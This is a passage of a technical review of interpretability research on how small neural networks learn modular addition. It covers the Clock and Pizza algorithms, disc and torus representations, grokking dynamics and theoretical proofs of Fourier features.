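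These gaps are large, but each test has a weakness. A network with constant attention adds the embeddings together before its first nonlinear step, so its gradients are almost certain to be symmetric whatever the hidden layer does next. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the logit varies. This matters because the logits of Yip and colleagues' network, which also has constant attention, fit the formula without the distance factor better than the one with it. Both results can be true, because the right answer's logit may vary only a little, with most of that variation coming from the distance.

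Zhong and colleagues also replaced the embeddings with just two of their principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most), which leaves a single circle. They call this circle isolation. Model A's overall accuracy was then 32.8 per cent, and it fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. When they kept six components, which form three circles, Model A reached 91.4 per cent and Model B 100 per cent.

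When each of Model A's three main circles was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The two formulas are so similar that each explains about 81 per cent of the other's variance. (Over all pairs, the distance factor averages about 2/π and its square averages ½, and (2/π)² divided by ½ is 0.81.) The 75 per cent figure is therefore not even partial support for the Clock, and a high figure for either formula means little until someone has tried the other.

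Isolating a circle also removes a correction that makes the distance factor less visible in the intact network. In Model A, this correction comes from three fainter circles at twice the main frequencies, and it has the same form as the one that Yip and colleagues later traced to individual neurons. Accuracy is a coarse measure of the correction's effect, because the logits can change considerably without changing which answer comes first. Zhong and colleagues relied on accuracy when they thought that the extra circles hardly mattered by the end of training. Alone, these circles gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy, against 99.7 per cent for the three main circles. (The 99.7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 91.4 per cent above.)

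### From one algorithm to the other

To see what determines the choice of algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers at different attention rates, a setting that moves from constant attention at 0, as in Model A, to ordinary attention at 1, as in Model B. On the two tests, networks with low rates looked like Pizzas and those with high rates looked like Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each head still produces only one weight for each input. Networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

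The researchers left most of the networks they trained out of this comparison. They included only those with nearly pure waves in the embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves, and the researchers left these networks for later study.

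McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a simple explanation for the loops. Two components plotted against each other form a circle if they have the same frequency. If their frequencies differ, they form a looping figure called a Lissajous curve, even when both are clean waves. This explains the shapes, but probably not why most of the excluded networks failed Zhong and colleagues' filter, which checks each component separately and so would pass clean waves of different frequencies. A network fails if its components mix frequencies or are not waves at all, and because the threshold is 99.5 per cent, a little mixing is enough.

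### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

More broadly, McCracken and colleagues claim that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. This matters for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained separately on similar tasks develop similar internal structures. If the hypothesis is true, what researchers learn from one network should carry over to others. Zhong and colleagues' result had looked like a counterexample on about the simplest task available.

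The proposed common algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose we want to find a number modulo 91 (7 × 13), and we know it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact narrows it down to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder, and the theorem guarantees that the two cosets share exactly one number.

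Modulo 66, the cosine of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it equals 1 exactly on the multiples of 6, which form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency has a period of about 6.09, so the peaks drift away from the multiples of 6. The cosine is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it stays positive for 16 steps of 6 in either direction. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the set of numbers within a given number of steps of a centre, where one step (here 6) is the jump that changes the wave's angle least.

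Each frequency then gives high scores to the numbers in an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and adding the scores across frequencies picks out the number that scores highly on all of them. In Nanda and colleagues' network, frequency 35 rules out an answer that nearly matches on frequency 14 this way.

How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m cosines of equal height, with frequencies chosen at random. They state that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

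m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. That means five frequencies for n = 113, the number that Nanda and colleagues found, and only nine for n = 5,000.

The formula's exact constants are less certain than they look, because the proof replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller and so overstates the gap between right and wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues call the approximation "quite bad" for some values. But there is a simpler reason to expect logarithmic growth, at least for prime n. At a random frequency, a wrong answer scores about zero on average, so the chance that its total stays close to m shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so m only has to grow in proportion to log n.

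The theorem shows that this many frequencies are enough, but the evidence that trained networks use this many is experimental. In Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand. The exceptions were networks with one hidden layer and no embedding matrix, which learned all the available frequencies, as He and colleagues also found. Adding an embedding matrix or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

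It is less clear that approximate cosets add much to the explanation. McCracken and colleagues prove that every first-layer neuron that receives a single-frequency wave fires on an approximate coset, but acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their broad definition. A better test is whether networks learn frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies, when the modulus allows exact cosets. They did modulo 66, but modulo 91 all frequencies were about equally common across 100,000 training runs, as they were for the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues saw this as a reason to generalise from exact cosets to approximate ones, but the result fits equally well with the simpler description that networks add cosines at a few frequencies, with no special role for remainders.

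### Discs and tori

McCracken and colleagues still allowed that the Clock and the Pizza might be different mechanisms at a lower level. Several of the same researchers later argued that even this difference mostly disappears. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from what a typical hidden neuron receives before its ReLU:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

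Here φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. Suppose that φ = ψ in every neuron. The expression then expands to

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

The two brackets are the same for all neurons of that frequency, so two numbers determine what the whole group receives. They are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, up to a factor of two, and over all pairs (a, b) they fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group receives four separate quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. The hidden layer doesn't receive cos(w(a + b)), which a Clock would supply, in either case.

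Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each model, they plotted the input to the neurons for one frequency. Two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in both models, and the plots showed the same disc. They found a torus only in networks without attention that have separate weights for a and b. This agrees with *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which reports that in two-layer networks the phases for the two inputs are independent and spread evenly around the circle.

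They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. A neuron whose two phases match should be most active where a = b. The recorded pairs mostly clustered near that line in the transformers, whether attention was constant or ordinary, and spread out widely in the torus networks. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while the constant-attention transformers and the torus networks were 0.20 apart.

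When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' tests, the torus networks scored at the Clock end of both, despite having no attention with which to multiply. We can see why by rewriting the neuron's input as

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2)

The distance factor remains, but φ − ψ now shifts it. Each neuron responds weakly at a different distance, so adding up many neurons evens out the weak spots. The total is close to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the tests detect whether each neuron's two phases match, not whether the network performs the Clock's multiplication.

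The two transformer designs still differ. Gradient symmetricity distinguishes them fairly well, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the difference "very strong" in their table. They also report that with ordinary attention, some neurons receive an additional wave that depends on a + b. So attention multiplies a little, as in the Clock, but most of what the hidden layer receives is the disc.

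### Recurrent networks and image generators

Two other studies looked for the same waves in different designs. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which takes its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state, on addition modulo 113. The trained network used six frequencies, and its output weights needed only 12 directions, two per frequency. Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy above 99 per cent. Removing them cumulatively lowered accuracy to 87 per cent after three, 28 per cent after four, and chance after all six. The parts of the final state that the output weights use matched combinations of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with errors of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

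Rangamani concludes that the network runs the procedure Nanda and colleagues described. The measurements support this for the start and end of the computation. But any of the mechanisms above would eventually produce waves in a + b, so finding them in the final state doesn't show how the network multiplied.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used images instead of symbols. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, had to draw the letter for the sum. With one fixed image per letter, the model used four frequencies. Kim and colleagues examined the input to the hidden layer along directions associated with the correct image and found the products from the addition identities, with the right signs and paired coefficients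 within 6 per cent of each other. The identities explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance.

With 256 different images per letter, the model needed an extra layer before attention to sort the images into classes. Kim and colleagues then interrupted image generation and inserted a noisy picture of a wrong answer. The model could correct the error early on but never from step 20 of 50 onwards. The concentration of power in a few frequencies broke down at about the same point. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which this breakdown accelerated most sharply predicted when correction would fail (R² = 0.84). Kim and colleagues infer that the model does the arithmetic first and then refines the picture in the remaining steps.

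### What makes two algorithms the same?

All three mechanisms can begin with the same circles, and their embeddings can have identical power spectra:

| | Clock | Disc (Pizza) | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hidden layer receives | Waves in a + b | The sum of the two points | Both points separately |
| Where a and b are multiplied | Attention | Hidden layer | Hidden layer |
| Score for answer c, without corrections | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| cos(w(a + b − c)) | cos(w(a + b − c)) |

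Whether these count as one algorithm depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to a standard graph search method, which is the same method whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. By that standard, all three columns describe one algorithm, which represents the inputs as waves, combines them, and adds up the scores from a few frequencies. From this description we can predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use. To predict that Model A, but not Model B, will fail at particular values of a − b when only one circle is kept, we also need to know how each network combines its inputs.

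The published models do show that it was a mistake to label a whole network a Clock because it has ordinary attention and circular embeddings. Model B, the standard example of a Clock, passes mostly a disc to its hidden layer, at least at the frequency examined. The original analysis had already pointed in this direction, since Nanda and colleagues found attention multiplying at only two of their five key frequencies.

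Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", which is harder to defend. They trained their networks on 90 per cent of the table with weak weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent and strong weight decay. In Kim and colleagues' diffusion model, products of waves dominate the input to the hidden layer, which is where they would appear in a Clock. If the hidden layers of Models A and B receive nearly the same disc, we also need to explain why Model B's accuracy does not depend on a − b when only one circle is left. The small extra wave in a + b might be responsible, and removing it from Model B would test this directly.

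A power spectrum of the embeddings cannot distinguish these cases, because it leaves out the phases and everything the network computes after the embeddings. A two-dimensional DFT of the hidden layer's input, taken before the ReLU, is more useful. It contains products of waves in a and b if attention has multiplied them, and only separate waves in a and b if the representation is a disc or a torus. Telling a disc from a torus also requires each neuron's phases for a and b.

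## Tracking frequencies during training

Once researchers know which frequencies a trained network relies on, they can measure how much each checkpoint saved during training relied on them. Nanda and colleagues did this to study the long delay before grokking, hoping that researchers might one day use similar measures to anticipate sudden new abilities in larger models.

### Restricted and excluded loss

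Both of their measures start from the two-dimensional DFT of the logits over a and b. For restricted loss, they keep the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, set everything else to zero, and recompute the loss. This shows how well the network would do using only the final algorithm's frequencies. For excluded loss, they remove only those waves and compute the loss on the training pairs.

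Excluded loss can separate memorising from calculating because the two should have different spectra. Nothing about a memorised table favours a few frequencies, so its power should be spread widely, like that of the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and deleting five of the 56 frequencies does little harm. The same deletion removes the whole Fourier procedure. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorisation for the training pairs, and rises as it comes to depend on the procedure.

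Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components. The Gini coefficient is close to 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate.

### Three phases

In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
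|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

Training loss falls in the first phase and stays flat through the second, while the network shifts from memorising the training pairs to computing their answers with the Fourier procedure. Held-out performance jumps only in the third phase, when that procedure is already in place. Until then, the memorised part of the network adds noise to the logits for pairs it has not seen. When Nanda and colleagues removed this noise by keeping only the key frequencies, accuracy on unseen pairs rose well before the full network's did.

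The four other runs of the same design went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times.

### What weight decay contributes

Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the Fourier procedure does not. Weight decay penalises large weights, so Nanda and colleagues propose that it drives both later phases. In their account, it favours the Fourier procedure over memorising during circuit formation, then removes the memorised part during cleanup, once the network no longer needs it. Consistent with this, the sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup.

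Changing the weight decay gave further support. In a typical run without any, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the Fourier circuit did not form at all. At modulus 53, where the table is small and memorising is cheap, networks with the standard setting never generalised, but networks with five times as much weight decay did. Nanda and colleagues also report that less weight decay slows grokking. (The average times they give, about 3,000 epochs at a setting of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, imply the opposite and may have been swapped.)

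Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, grokked without weight decay in all three runs at each of two dropout rates. Their embeddings were not sparse in frequency, with Gini coefficients of about 0.2, compared with 0.55 to 0.8 for networks trained with weight decay. Yet they answered at least 99.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. So networks can generalise without the sharp rise in sparsity that marks cleanup in the main run.

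### The problem of hindsight

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and which researchers identify from the finished network. These measures are therefore useful for explaining a jump that has already happened, but not for forecasting one. They also count a frequency that grew early and later died out as part of the memorised solution.

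Nanda and colleagues mention that one can avoid choosing frequencies by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest. The curves looked much the same. But this version still assumes that waves are the right thing to look for, and it gives no threshold at which held-out accuracy should jump. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

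### The Fourier fraction

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use a measure called the Fourier fraction, which doesn't require choosing frequencies. They record each hidden neuron's activations on all p² inputs and subtract the neuron's mean. Then they replace each activation with the neuron's average over all input pairs that have the same sum a + b. The Fourier fraction is the sum of squares after this averaging divided by the sum of squares before it. In the two-dimensional DFT, this is the share of power in waves of any frequency that depend only on a + b.

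A fraction of 1 would mean that every neuron depends only on a + b, but even a very good network can have a much lower fraction. Suppose each neuron squares the sum of a wave in a and an equally strong wave in b. The square contains waves in a + b and a − b with amplitude 1, and waves in 2a and 2b with amplitude ½. Power is proportional to amplitude squared, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼), or 0.4.

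In their main experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The training method moves the weights by a step of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep changing while the loss is flat. Before starting these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that period, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Meanwhile, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

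This confirms that a network's internal structure can change while its training loss stays flat, but it doesn't clearly separate circuit formation from cleanup. The power in waves of a + b grew by only 22 to 31 per cent over the period, while the total power fell to about a fifth of its starting value. Most of the rise in the fraction therefore came from the fall in all other power. Some of the power that disappeared probably came from the large random weights these networks started with, not from memorised answers.

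The experiment also showed that the hidden neurons could support accurate answers thousands of updates before the network produced them. At intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs and leaving the network itself unchanged. With the refitted weights, held-out accuracy first reached 90 per cent at update 6,500 in every run, whereas with the networks' own output weights it reached that level between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

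In a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the same refit lagged behind the network. The refit weighted all 56 frequencies equally, while the network's final internal state contained only 7 to 13 of them. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the refit to the eight frequencies with the most power on the training data, it reached 50 per cent held-out accuracy before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. The network's own logits, restricted to the same eight frequencies, reached that accuracy about as early.

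That last test follows the logic of restricted loss but chooses its frequencies from the training data alone, so it is good evidence that the gap between having the procedure and answering correctly is not an artefact of choosing frequencies in hindsight. The lead is short, though, in runs of roughly 9,000 to 14,000 updates, and it is little help in predicting when the jump will come. The flat-loss result also depends on the set-up. In one-hidden-layer networks trained at moduli 47, 61 and 101, none of the ten runs at each modulus met the joint criterion for loss, features and accuracy.

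### How early do the waves appear?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network does not use the final frequencies during memorisation. Work on networks without attention suggests that the waves may already be present then. A study by He and colleagues also found a memorisation phase, followed by two phases of generalisation, but in their account the memorising network is already a distorted version of the Fourier solution, which fits the training data but fails on other inputs. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different rates, and later proofs describe this competition.

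*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks whose input weights were close to square waves and whose main phases followed the usual rule that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Both patterns largely survived even when many training labels were wrong, which kept the networks from generalising. Idealised networks built from the phases of these networks reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.40 per cent for the originals. The same procedure gave substantial accuracy for networks that had fitted their training data but not yet grokked. The paper concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm that is already there.

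The reconstruction replaces the network's noisy weights with clean waves, so it shows that the weights contain the right phases but not that the network is already computing with them. The two accounts are compatible because restricted and excluded loss measure the network's output, and a wave can be present in the weights for a long time before it has much effect on that output. "Circuit formation" may then be a misleading name for a phase in which existing waves grow strong enough to noticeably affect the output.

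### Different ways of training

Nearly all this evidence comes from networks trained in similar ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule. A learning rule here includes both the method that assigns each neuron its share of the error and the optimiser that turns those shares into weight changes. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31. One variant, credit equalisation, gives every neuron in the first hidden layer an error signal of the same size.

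To test whether the networks still used waves, Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 possible frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, then kept or removed some of them. They added a control that the original ablations lacked, repeating the test with frequencies drawn at random. With four frequencies, held-out accuracy was:

| | Standard training | Credit equalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the four strongest | 57% | 42% |
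| Keep four at random | 21% | 23% |
| Remove the four strongest | 44% | 73% |
| Remove four at random | 83% | 87% |

Both networks depend on their strongest frequencies more than on random ones, and the equalised network spreads this dependence more widely.

Sager and colleagues also fitted sums of cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. The fit explained 57 per cent of the variance under standard training, 42 per cent under credit equalisation, and 90 per cent under a method that steers the network's output with a feedback controller. The first two figures are far below the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues found. But under those two methods, the cosines fitted on the training pairs alone still classified every held-out pair correctly. The unexplained part differed between random starts, so there is little sign of a second shared algorithm.

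Sager and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same algorithm for every rule they grok. The evidence supports this for the waves and their sums. It is weaker for how the networks multiply, because the check to rule out the Pizza algorithm relies partly on distance irrelevance, a test that networks with separate weights for a and b can pass without multiplying as the Clock algorithm does.

Several rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each gradient, did not lead to grokking. Networks trained with them fitted the training data but stayed near zero held-out accuracy for 15,000 epochs. To test the weight-decay account, Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in directions that have no effect on the training outputs. Weight decay should clear these directions, since fitting the training data requires no weight there. The average amount was 5.3 to 8.5 for rules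 that led to grokking and 26 to 135 for rules that led only to memorisation, and individual runs in the two groups did not overlap. This fits the idea of cleanup well, although the measure did not predict which runs would grok under the same rule.

They also measured when standard training comes to rely on fewer neurons. When the network first fitted its training data, nearly all 256 first-layer neurons had similar output weights. By the time held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent, the effective number of neurons had fallen to around 60 per cent of the layer, and it hardly changed afterwards. But networks trained with credit equalisation grokked while using 99 per cent of the layer, so generalising does not require a network to discard neurons. The dropout runs showed that it does not require sparse embeddings either.

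### The directions in which weights move

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, studied changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. Xu collected 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights of a two-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97 and computed the main directions the updates shared. The analysis is "spectral" in the matrix sense, because Xu ranked these directions by how much of the movement they accounted for and looked for a gap between the leading directions and the rest.

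Xu compared 36 runs, covering six operations with and without weight decay. The gap between the second and third values shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, but in only one of the other 24. Xu interprets the shrinking gap as a sign that the updates are concentrating in a few directions. However, the gap is an absolute size, so it would also shrink if all the updates became smaller. The comparison also uses values from after grokking, so it cannot be used to predict grokking.

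To find out what each direction does, Xu shifts the weights slightly along it, measures how far the network's internal state moves for each input pair, averages over pairs with the same answer, and takes the DFT of those averages. For addition, the three leading directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, which held 33, 16 and 40 per cent of their power respectively, compared with about 2 per cent for an even spread. The fourth direction peaked at frequency 8 with 18 per cent, more than the second direction's 16 per cent, so the leading directions are less clearly separated from the lesser ones.

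Multiplication gave a similar single peak once Xu relabelled the numbers to turn it into addition. For subtraction, the leading directions peaked at three different frequencies and were no more concentrated than the rest. For a² + b², none of five Fourier bases produced a dominant peak. The subtraction result is puzzling because subtracting b is the same as adding −b, so the task has the same symmetry as addition. Xu argues that the frequencies are selected during training, but the spectra for these comparisons come from one random seed, after the network had grokked. They show which frequencies the weights were still adjusting at that point, but not when training settled on them.

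## Proofs that training produces Fourier features

Researchers have repeatedly found Fourier features in trained networks, but this doesn't explain why training produces them. Several groups have tried to prove that it should. Some of their theorems show that a network built from Fourier features can solve modular addition, some that such a network is the best possible by a stated criterion, and some that gradient descent reaches one. The first two kinds of theorem don't establish that training will find such a network.

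The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and no attention, and most replace the ReLU with squaring. This makes the mathematics much easier, because squaring a sum of waves multiplies the waves together directly.

### A solution built from waves

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights that solve the task. Each hidden neuron has a single frequency. It adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and squares the sum. Its output weights form a wave in *c* whose phase is the sum of the two input phases.

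Suppose first that both inputs share the phase φ, as in the networks of He and colleagues. The square expands to

1 + cos(w(a − b)) + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ)

The neuron multiplies this by its output weight, cos(wc + 2φ). If the neurons' phases cover the circle evenly, adding up their contributions amounts to averaging over φ. The first two terms do not depend on φ and the output weight averages to zero, so they drop out. For the other three we can use

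cos(x + 2φ) cos(y + 2φ) = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y + 4φ)

where the last part also averages to zero. That leaves the score given earlier for He and colleagues' networks:

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The last two terms come from each input's wave multiplying itself, and they raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. Summing over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies shows how large this effect is. The sum of cos(2πks/p) over these frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if s is a multiple of p and −½ otherwise. The right answer therefore scores p/4 − ½, the answers 2a and 2b score p/8 − ½, and every other answer scores −½. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, for example, the right answer, 8, scores 5.25, the answers 6 and 10 score 2.375 each, and the other 20 score −0.5 each.

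The right answer's logit is p/8 higher than the next highest, and larger weights widen this gap until the softmax gives the right answer nearly all the probability. If a = b, the three peaks coincide and the gap is even larger.

These false peaks come from the same distance factor as in the Pizza. At a single frequency, the three terms combine into cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is never larger at c = 2a or c = 2b than at the right answer. The false peaks appear only in the sum over frequencies, because the factor weakens some frequencies more than others.

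Gromov's solution avoids them by giving the two inputs separate random phases, φ and ψ. The term for 2a then becomes ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + φ − ψ), which averages out over many neurons. Only the term in a + b − c has no random phase, so it remains after averaging.

Gromov also trained networks with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and their phases clustered around values that satisfy the same rule. These networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the random-phase formula requires, presumably because training can adjust each phase. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between the formula and one neuron in a model trained on compositional arithmetic, which illustrates the formula but doesn't show how well it fits the other neurons.

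The same weights also work with ReLUs if the layer is wide enough. Gromov showed this by experiment, and Wang and colleagues later proved that the chance of a wrong answer falls to zero as the layer widens. Their bound is very loose. At p = 113, it gives no guarantee until the layer has about nine billion neurons, compared with 512 in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. This is partly because the bound allows for the case where every neuron has the same frequency.

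### The largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) looked for the network with the largest margin among all those that solve the task. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the input pair where this lead is smallest. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so they compared only networks whose weights have the same overall size. They measured this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is computed by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root.

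They prove that, for the complete table and at least 4(p − 1) neurons with squared activation, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron's input and output weights are waves of one frequency, with equal amplitudes and an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property comes from a trade-off between frequencies. Averaged over all input pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one for each set of weights. The limit on size applies to the squares of the amplitudes, so a frequency with a share s of the neuron's total squared amplitude can contribute in proportion to s^(3/2). Splitting that total evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × (½)^(3/2), or 71 per cent, of what one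 frequency would give, so a neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency.

Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons into a network in which every wrong answer trails the correct one by the same amount on every pair. Its smallest lead therefore equals its average lead, and no network of that size has a larger average, so none can have a larger margin. The equal leads also explain the second property, because logits with one high value and all the rest equal have the same power at every frequency, as the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 does.

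The theorem goes beyond showing that sinusoidal weights can solve the task, since other weights can solve it too. Morwani and colleagues give an example of a squared-activation network that answers every pair correctly with weights that are not sparse in frequency, but its margin is smaller than that of the sinusoidal solution.

The link to training is weaker. It relies on an earlier theorem that the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero, but gradient descent need not reach the lowest loss. In the experiments it came close, and nearly all of each neuron's input power ended up at one frequency. With ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, at p = 71, the strongest frequency held about 90 per cent of the power.

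The proof depends on the unusual norm. A neuron's output is cubic in its weights, so with a norm based on cubes, the average lead does not depend on how the budget is divided among neurons. With ordinary weight decay, which penalises squares, the average lead would be largest if the entire budget went to one neuron, but a single neuron cannot give every wrong answer the same deficit.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. The activation becomes a kth power, the norm uses the power k + 1, and the required width is 2^(2k−2)(p − 1), which quadruples with each extra number. They trained a network with 2,944 neurons, the width the theorem requires, to add four numbers modulo 47, using half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Each neuron had one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 23 frequencies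 almost evenly. Li and colleagues present the result as an explanation of why gradient descent tends to find Fourier solutions, but their theorem, like the original, describes only the best network.

### Competition inside each neuron

He et al. analysed training itself, using gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their proofs assume squared activation, training on the complete table, and very small starting weights. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so neurons hardly affect one another. Lowering the loss is then approximately the same as raising the average margin, so early training optimises much the same objective that Morwani et al. studied.

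The frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another at this stage either. For each frequency, let α be the amplitude in the input weights, β the amplitude in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Then

dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The amplitudes grow fastest when D is zero, and D shrinks faster when the amplitudes are large. Larger amplitudes also grow proportionally faster. For an aligned frequency with α = √2 β, a ratio that the equations preserve, dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one of two such frequencies starts 10 per cent weaker than the other, it will have grown only about ninefold by the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, and the stronger one will be about twelve times as large.

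He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. In their experiments, frequencies did best if they started with large amplitudes and good alignment. The proof covers only the case where all of a neuron's frequencies start with equal amplitudes, and shows that the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability.

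Their theorem on phases makes the stronger assumption that each neuron starts with only one frequency. Under this assumption, the output phase converges to twice the input phase while the weights are still small. The output amplitude has to grow only about eightfold for sin D to fall to a thousandth of its initial value. In the limit of infinitely many neurons with random starting phases, the final phases are also evenly spread around the circle, which is the symmetry that cancels the unwanted terms in the derivation above.

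These predictions match the patterns in the paper's main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, but that network used ReLUs. Networks with squared activation often trained badly, with a few well-aligned neurons growing much faster than the others and dominating the output. The proof describes the same kind of runaway growth for frequencies.

There is good evidence that the change of activation matters little to the finished network. When He and colleagues replaced the trained network's ReLUs with squaring or absolute values, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With x or x³, it fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. This fits Yip and colleagues' analysis, in which only the |x|/2 part of the ReLU contributes. Like squaring, that part has the same value for x and −x.

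This test does not show that ReLU networks train the same way. For ReLU networks, He and colleagues prove only that if a neuron already has a single frequency, a gradient step mostly reinforces it. Some of the step goes into multiples of that frequency, in amounts that shrink roughly as the inverse square of the multiple.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the same single-frequency neurons and aligned phases when each input is a list of numbers, and later work extends the proofs to other groups. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which frequencies appear across the whole network when the inputs are shifted copies of a fixed signal instead of one-hot vectors. With p = 20 and a signal made of three waves of different strengths, a squared-activation network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last. A one-hot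 vector has equal power at all frequencies, so it doesn't rank them this way. This is consistent with the idea that chance determines which frequencies a network learns in ordinary modular addition.

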